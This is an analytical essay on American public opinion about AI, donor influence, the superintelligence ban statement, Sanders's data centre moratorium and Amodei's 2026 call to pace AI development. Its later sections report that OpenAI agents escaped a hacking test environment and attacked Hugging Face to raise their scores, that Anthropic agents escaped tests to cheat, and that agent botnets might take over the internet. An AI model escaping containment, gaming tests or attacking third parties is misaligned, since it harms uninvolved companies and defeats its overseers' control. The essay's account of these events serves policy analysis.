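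Some of the best evidence on this point comes from Weiss-Blatt, a critic of effective altruism. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* collects years of forum posts in which leading effective altruists said that they cared most about AI but should recruit people by talking about global poverty. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and new members. That is a serious complaint about honesty, though some of the people she quotes were objecting to the practice. But her evidence is hard to reconcile with Sacks's story, because people who were hiding their fear of AI from newcomers were not, at that time, spreading it across the country.

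The network was also hardly a secret by the time Sacks described it. Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff wrote an academic chapter about it, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, that anyone can download.

The claim is much stronger when limited to elites. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but the examples are specific. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early contributor to the forum, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a workshop run by an allied organisation. Grants helped sustain that community, but they can't fully explain its influence, because these AI leaders are wealthy and well informed, could have dismissed the argument, and had a commercial reason to do so.

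### The gap between China and the United States

The polling figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University's AI Index reported the following spring. Ipsos asked, without mentioning extinction, whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Someone could answer no because they dislike customer service chatbots, without having heard of effective altruism.

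The survey's results from other countries are a bigger problem for Sacks's argument. In Indonesia 80% saw more benefits than drawbacks, and in Thailand 77% did. Canada, at 40%, was almost level with the United States, and the Netherlands, at 36%, was below it. Money aimed at Washington would not explain why the Dutch were more pessimistic than Americans. The pattern looks more like a divide between much of Asia and the richer West than the result of spending by a few American foundations.

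Several other things could explain that gap. People in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with rising incomes, while many Americans associate it with social media and lost jobs. The Chinese government promotes AI and controls the press, so Chinese readers see less criticism of it. Ipsos also warns that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban and educated than the general population, which probably inflates the figure. Nobody has shown how much of the gap each of these explains. Comparing two countries that differ in so many ways can't isolate the effect of donations.

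Change over time within one country is a better test, because most of those differences stay fixed. Between 2022 and 2024, the donors' groups published both of the famous open letters, and warnings of extinction reached the front pages. In that time, the share of Americans who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by four percentage points. A defender of Sacks could answer that it would have risen further without the campaign, and cite Britain, where it rose by eight. But effective altruism began in Oxford and has been at least as prominent in British AI policy as in American, so if Sacks were right, Britain should have seen a smaller rise.

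### The industry's own spending

Technology companies also pay to influence the debate. Five of the largest (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) together put almost $69 million into federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Much of that lobbying had nothing to do with AI, and much of the donors' $1 billion didn't go to lobbying. The $1 billion also covers many years of grants and an unusual windfall, while the $69 million covers a single year, so comparing the totals without explaining this makes the donors' spending look much larger relative to the companies' than it is.

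Election money allows a closer comparison because its purpose is clear. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, but a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. In August 2025, three months before Sacks's posts, investors and executives in the AI industry announced a super PAC called Leading the Future to support candidates who favour light regulation in the 2026 midterms. News reports at the time put its initial funding at more than $100 million. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, put it at $200 million, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz. Alexander belongs to the rationalist movement and opposes the super PAC, so the lower figure is safer to use.

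On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. This is a fifth of the lower figure for Leading the Future, although both groups have other donors. Because the money comes from an AI company, the contest isn't simply between the industry and philanthropists. Sacks has also accused Anthropic of acting for commercial reasons, which is a separate claim.

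The people who fund work on AI risk and the people who profit from AI are likely to overlap more. In August 2026 Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers*, a partisan article, predicted that newly rich employees of AI companies would give away the equivalent of ten Andrew Carnegies, much of it through organisations such as Coefficient Giving. If so, the largest funders of work on AI risk will soon be people whom AI made rich. Their influence would then worry someone who shares Sacks's suspicions even more. But it would be strange for people who thought the technology worthless, or wanted to stifle it, to have made their money from it.

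A person who thinks $1 billion is enough to manufacture fear should at least ask what the industry's millions are manufacturing.

### What would show that money changed minds

To show that donors changed public opinion, a researcher would need evidence that people who encountered the funded messages became more worried about AI than similar people who didn't, that the effect lasted, and that the messages reached enough people to shift opinion overall.

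Messages can have some effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every version raised their concern, and stories about a named victim raised it more than statistics did. However, the experimenters measured concern just before and after the reading. People may have guessed what answer was expected when they saw the same question again, and the effect may be gone in a week.

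A larger experiment, with more than 10,000 participants, compared different accounts of AI's dangers. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that stories of future catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about job losses, bias and disinformation. The rise in concern gives Sacks a little support, but the result also suggests that such stories aren't the main source of people's unease. Adelstein had made the same point to Roytburg, that most people's fears about AI are not the ones the billionaires talk about.

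*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Existential risk came last in every demographic group, while jobs and children came first. Weiss-Blatt concluded that years of extinction stories had failed to resonate with the public, in a 2026 newsletter issue headlined "The Public Isn’t Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings" (listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*). Sacks had earlier used her figures to argue that donors had brainwashed America, but if she is right, the donors did not succeed.

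The audience was also small, at least until recently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on elite institutions before AI safety groups turned to social media. One group's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. Paying established creators drew far more. One such video got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow, sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI, got 1.8 million. Even if each of those 3.4 million views came from a different American adult who went from liking AI to fearing it, a national poll would shift by only a little over one percentage point, and the gap Sacks wanted to explain is 44 points. Viewers talk to other people, and news coverage reaches many more than any video, so the donors' influence could be larger than this, but the claim that they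 manufactured the fear would have to rest on effects well beyond these views.

The accusation could become more accurate than it was when Sacks made it. Campaigners have read the message tests too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends talking about harms closer to home, and Transformer suggests that economic grievances may be what gets extinction "on the table". If groups whose donors fear extinction start paying for videos about jobs and children, polls that find Americans worried about jobs and children will no longer show that the donors played no part in those worries. The worries might still be well founded. But to measure the donors' effect, researchers would then have to run the campaign in some randomly chosen cities and not others, as advertisers do, and survey people in both groups a few months later.

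## The superintelligence statement, data centre moratoriums and public opinion

Two calls to restrain AI in late 2025 drew much of their support from people far outside effective altruism. One was a statement against superintelligence, whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. The other was Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI.

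### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier organised the pause letter, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both a broad scientific consensus that it would be developed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

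The statement proposes a moratorium, since its ban has conditions and no end date. Stuart Russell, who signed it, denied this in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description understates the proposal, because a company that had proved its system safe would still have to wait for the public to agree, which ordinary safety rules don't require.

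The statement is narrower than the pause letter because it would allow successors to today's models that weren't superintelligent. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release uses a lower threshold, "most cognitive tasks", so a ban based on that definition would take effect sooner. Hardin also writes that the signers want controllable tools for specific problems rather than a slowdown. In practice, a ban would probably slow frontier AI well before anyone reached superintelligence, because developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it and would have to stop somewhat below the threshold.

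The preamble to the superintelligence statement lists extinction last, after economic obsolescence, disempowerment, threats to national security, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. Someone could sign the statement because of any one of these concerns.

### Who signed, and what they said

The signers from the right included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Other signers included Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell were the best-known computer scientists to sign. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the statement without hostility when it had just over 29,000 signatures.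 The Future of Life Institute later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Some signers explained themselves in the press release, and their reasons varied widely. Russell cited the risk of extinction. Moore said superintelligent machines would be dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Robinson feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies want to "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements, which is an objection to existing products. The institute chose these quotations, so we can't infer from them what most signers believed. Nobody has interviewed the statement's signers as Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signers of the pause letter.

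The accusations about motive don't easily fit this group. The institute had received a huge gift from Vitalik Buterin, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the campaign one donor's money paid for. But Bannon, Robinson and an adviser to the Pope don't share a funder, a business interest or a creed. A critic who thinks they all share an apocalyptic belief has to explain why so many of them talk about dignity, children and jobs. But their agreement is poor evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous, since most of them know no more about AI than other educated people.

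The institute also released a poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because the other 95% include anyone who was unsure and anyone who wanted fast development with a few rules. The 64% figure bears on the statement, but it doesn't cover the statement's condition about public buy-in.

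### Sanders and the data centres

Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres on December 16, 2025, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Environmental campaigners had already asked for one. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Sanders went further with the bill to ban superintelligent systems.

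Sanders has given at least four reasons for stopping construction, and they don't support it equally well.

His first concern was jobs. In his December video, which Futurism's *If We Don't Get It* quotes, he asked how people would survive without an income if AI and robots eliminated millions of jobs. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power, so companies would probably automate more slowly. But the moratorium wouldn't help anyone who lost a job anyway, and it would put some construction workers out of work.

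Later in December, in remarks that the conservative radio station WCBM reproduced, Sanders said that data centres were raising nearby residents' electricity bills. His office's February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, added concerns about land and water. Of the four reasons, the strain on local resources is the one that a construction ban addresses most directly. An obvious alternative to a ban is to make data centres supply or pay for their own power.

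The moratorium is least suited to his complaint about concentrated wealth. He wanted it to "give democracy a chance to catch up" and to make technology serve more than the richest 1%. But halting construction would make existing data centres scarcer and more valuable, and the largest technology companies own many of them.

Sanders also argued for the bill on safety grounds. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites the 2023 pause letter and warns of a race to be first to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Data centres are a sensible place to slow AI development because frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power and buildings are easier to inspect than software. But a moratorium on new data centres is a crude measure, since companies could keep training more powerful models in the ones they already have.

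Someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd could still support the moratorium because they worry about their power bill. According to the same announcement, more than 100 communities have imposed their own moratoriums and 12 states are considering them. Denver announced one in February. Sanders praised the local officials who supported such bans for their concern about land, water and electricity.

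### The argument about China

David Sacks replied to Sanders that a moratorium would give China the lead in AI. This argument deserves more consideration than many others against a slowdown because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An American law binds companies building in America, while Chinese companies can continue. If AI determines which country is stronger, the United States would lose by stopping alone. If AI is also dangerous, stopping alone would leave the most dangerous systems under the control of a government that American voters can't influence.

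The bill would partly address Sacks's objection by banning exports of American AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. The ban would slow a rival that relied on American chips, but China makes its own chips and could make more, so the protection would weaken the longer a moratorium lasted. The objection is therefore strongest against an open-ended halt by one country and weaker against a short one.

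American voters seem to find the argument less persuasive than Washington does. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. RCR Wireless News' *University of Maryland survey found that support for AI regulation crosses party* reported a similar result from a 2025 survey. Respondents worried about China getting ahead, but worried more that nobody would deal with AI's harms until after they had happened.

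### How many Americans want AI to slow down

In the same AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between September 24 and 28, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast.

A majority already thought AI was moving too fast before AI executives spent much of September warning the public, so those warnings do not fully explain the result. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 60% of registered voters in January said the use of AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The questions and samples differed, so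 the small gaps between these figures mean little.

Other measures were just as steady. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55% of Americans said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults found 66% on a similar question.

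Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned jumped once, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT became famous and both open letters about AI risk came out during that jump, so the timing can't show whether the product or the warnings raised concern. This trend supports Sacks's claim about donors better than his comparison with China does. But most of the campaigning on social media came after 2023, when concern hardly changed.

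### How the wording changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with random samples and found more pessimists than optimists in every one. The size of the gap depended on the answers offered. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In an October Ipsos survey with no middle option, 42% said AI was good for society, but just 2% called it "extremely good", while 17% called it "extremely bad".

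Questions about extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely. Roser takes this to show that most Americans believe the risk exists, which is true only if even a very small risk counts.

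Two weeks later, Ipsos asked a stricter question, about which risks were high. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report on the poll carried by The Pulse of NH, puts the share who saw a high risk of human extinction at 33%. That is less than half of Quinnipiac's figure, though nothing suggests that Americans had become less worried in between. A third of the country is still a large share for a belief that critics attribute to a small sect.

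What people say they want done about AI also depends on the options a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A Politico poll that month asked about a pause instead, and 48% wanted one, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know, according to *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze. A politician could therefore truthfully say that three in four Americans want AI to slow down or stop, and an opponent could truthfully say that fewer than half want a pause.

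Most poll questions also mention no drawbacks, or only one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", but many of them would have seen a slowdown as a benefit. Researchers at the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation try to make the choice harder. They brief people on each proposal and show them arguments for and against it that experts from both sides have reviewed, according to The Fulcrum.

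The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025 and found that they took seriously the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but that majorities of both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals. In newer results, published in its *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favoured a government test of new AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan.

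These large majorities do not show support for slowing AI development. A lender's software, for example, could pass a bias test without delaying any frontier model. The survey's closest proposal to a slowdown was an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, which large majorities of both parties also favoured. But in a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently on AI regulation rather than coordinate with other countries. Republicans may favour a treaty more when the question describes what it would do than when the alternative is American independence. The Fox result is worrying for supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

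Roser left out polls of people who volunteer for online surveys, because such polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) also surveyed volunteers. It weighted their answers by age, education, party and other traits, which helps, but weighting can't correct for people who click carelessly.

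### What people worry about most

Americans worry more about what people will do with AI, and about jobs and money, than about machines that turn on humanity. Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the Ipsos poll, extinction came well below the other dangers that people rated as high risks:

- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems;
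- 65% for the loss of many jobs;
- 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI;
- 54% for greater economic inequality.

A spring 2026 Chapman University survey of Americans' fears had a similar result. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of it hurting the economy seventh. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they usually do.

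Price seems to matter a great deal to public opinion on data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes another Politico poll, in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named lost jobs. Support for building a data centre nearby was 37%, but it fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to energy bills and 12% if it would add $50. The added cost must explain the drop, since the danger from AI is the same in all three versions of the question.

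The AP-NORC poll is harder to interpret. About as many people wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI as wanted it to protect workers, but this does not show that the fear of losing control is as widespread as the fear of unemployment. "Human control" could mean stopping a machine from taking over, or making sure that a person reviews an insurance claim. Respondents could also call every priority very important without choosing among them.

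These worries can mix in one person. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern was losing his job, and imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. A pollster could accurately record him as worried about jobs or about killer robots.

### Do stories of extinction crowd out other worries?

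Many critics of the pause letter argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues criticised the reasoning behind that argument, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of it experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their study, which had more than 10,000 participants, also bears on whether donors' messages work.

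Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing quality similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

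The participants were volunteers from an online panel. That would be a serious weakness in a poll, but it matters less in an experiment that compares groups drawn at random from the same panel.

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment still thought bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe, though they expected the two kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

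An exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They repeated the question in the third experiment with a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Their published p-value implies that the true effect in that experiment probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. Reading about extinction could still distract people slightly from immediate harms, but an effect as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

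This is good evidence that five headlines about extinction don't make people forget about other harms, but weaker evidence about years of such headlines. Ratings also may not be the best test, because a person can raise one without lowering another, whereas attention and money given to one problem aren't available for the next. A senator with time for one AI bill this year has to choose between problems, which Hoes and Gilardi's participants didn't have to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but says that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

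### How much of the support depends on fear of extinction

Some of the demand for a slowdown clearly doesn't come from fear of extinction. In the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 33% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk also thought AI was developing too fast, nearly half of the "too fast" group (31 of the 64 points) would not see a high risk. Among Republicans the share would be more than half, since 54% said "too fast" and 24% saw a high risk.

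Quinnipiac's looser question allows a very different conclusion. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. Because those figures add up to 150%, at least 50% of respondents must hold both views, and as many as 73% could. At that upper limit, nearly everyone who wants a slowdown would have some fear for humanity's survival, though it might be minor compared with their everyday worries.

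Even knowing exactly how many people hold both opinions wouldn't show whether one causes the other. None of these pollsters asked people who want a slowdown why they want it, or whether they would still want it if they were sure that AI could never kill everyone. Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which they gave some participants good reasons to think extinction impossible, then asked all participants about a slowdown. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about a petition for responsible AI and about policies to govern AI, but their article is mainly about how people rated the risks.

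## Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down and the evidence behind it

Polls had shown for months that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. On September 12, 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, agreed. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. In January he had asked only for limited rules, so he had to explain what had changed since then.

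Amodei's two main reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked another company. Neither reason depends on estimating the chance of extinction, and people can check at least part of each.

### Three steps, none of them a halt

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order.

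He calls the first "embedded evaluators". Outsiders would work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

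Under "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could hinder such an agreement. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause. Amodei wants governments to help solve it. Altman thinks companies can start work on shared standards without an antitrust exemption or a new law.

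"Global coordination" would bring in authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and others can verify that they comply. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. These two aims are hard to combine, because China has little reason to join a slowdown meant to keep it behind.

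Amodei wrote explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expects AI to keep advancing fast.

### Sorting the reasons

Amodei's essay mixes claims about the past with claims about the future and claims about what people ought to value.

| Amodei's reason | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Since about the summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI helps to build AI | Measured trend, plus a claim about its cause |
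| Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI | Forecast |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Observed event |
| Similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic | Observed events |
| Within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet | Forecast |
| Commercial competition can make the risks worse | Forecast, from a general argument about incentives |
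| An extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk | Forecast |
| Building AI too fast is reckless | Value judgement |
| Society must have a say in how people use AI, and more time to deliberate is good | Value judgement |

Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on forecasts. Their number is not an objection in itself, because any argument for precaution has to include forecasts. But faster progress and the July attack are reasons to slow down only if something worse is likely to follow. Faster progress would be good news if people could control the results, and the attack injured nobody and did little economic damage.

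### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, their agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR found about 700 agents had taken part in the attack over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

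OpenAI agrees with the three investigators on the main point. It had good reason to play the attack down, but it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Its agreement matters because one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, so a sceptic might suspect that they found what they expected.

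The incident showed that a large number of agents can work together on an attack that nobody asked for, against a company that had no part in their task. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The incident is much weaker evidence of how often AI products would do this in ordinary use, because the models were running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test, and the main one was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

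It also did not show that the agents wanted power. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. That may fairly describe their behavior, but "devoted" suggests a motive, which is harder to establish. The Decoder reported that METR now wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, partly to find out what drove the agents.

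Evidence from outside Anthropic supports Amodei's claim that the problem is industry-wide, and he is right that nobody should treat what happened in July as one company's bad luck. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic had also reported that its own agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks.

Someone could accept all of this and still reject a slowdown, because the obvious remedy for agents escaping a test environment is a more secure environment, which companies can build without slowing anything else. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, companies also have to train agents that don't try to escape, which is a harder research problem and may take time. The case for slowing down depends a good deal on whether they are right, and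 one incident isn't enough to establish that.

### From two companies to the whole internet

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI improves.

July's attack reached at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, cost about $10 billion, and Amodei's figure is at least twenty times that. To do that much damage, agents would have to become far more capable within a year and beat defenders who would have better AI too. They would also have to remain as badly aligned as OpenAI's were, even though every company now knows about the problem. This last condition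 is an assumption, which Amodei states openly.

Public evidence about AI's hacking ability gives him some support. In April, Anthropic restricted a model called Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in the ability to find them. That lead makes a forecast for the next 6 to 12 months less outlandish. But Epoch could confirm only part of the leap, and agents trying to take over the entire internet would presumably need to find new flaws as well as exploit known ones.

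The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027. If no botnet has appeared by the end of it, he won't strictly have been wrong, because he wrote only that agents "could be capable" of creating one. A better forecast would specify a test, such as taking over a given share of an isolated network, and the date by which a model will pass it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last one people get. Cotra labelled this a personal opinion. It is also a forecast, and the investigation's factual findings do not depend on it or prove it.

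### The employees' letter

Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list made that day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives.

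The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stressed that it was only for preparation.

The signers' reasons mostly concerned the automation of AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating it, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Society might need more time to deal with new risks, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

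This argument from uncertainty supports the modest request, because someone who gives runaway self-improvement a 10% chance could still want the tools to be ready. It is a much weaker argument for slowing down now.

The signatures are some evidence, because the signers can see more of what happens inside AI companies than almost anyone else. But readers can't inspect what the signers have seen. Only 70 of the first 1,134 left a public comment, so most signers' reasons are unclear, as are those of most people who signed the pause letter.

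That month, Altman also said on a podcast that OpenAI "may have to" pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. This was a notable change for someone Axios called a leading proponent of faster AI, although his wording did not commit him to doing so.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

People use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. In the strong sense, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says of this, "We are not there yet". In the weaker sense, AI does a growing share of the work and people do the rest. Amodei was using the weaker sense when he said it is "starting to happen", so continued human involvement doesn't refute his claim.

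Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Decoder (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's production systems, but cautioned that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

For example, suppose a research project takes 100 days (these numbers are invented), of which people spend 40 writing code and 60 running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes 5 days instead of 40, so the project takes 65 days and research is about one and a half times as fast. For the same coding speedup to make research twice as fast, coding would need to take up about 57 of the original 100 days. Eight times as much code also isn't necessarily eight times as much useful work, since nobody knows how much of the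 extra code was worth writing.

The best published evidence against Amodei comes from a rival, Google DeepMind, whose *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but about 88% of code changes still need human editing, and people remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong. Anthropic and DeepMind both use AI to write most of their code but report different effects on speed, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of acceleration.

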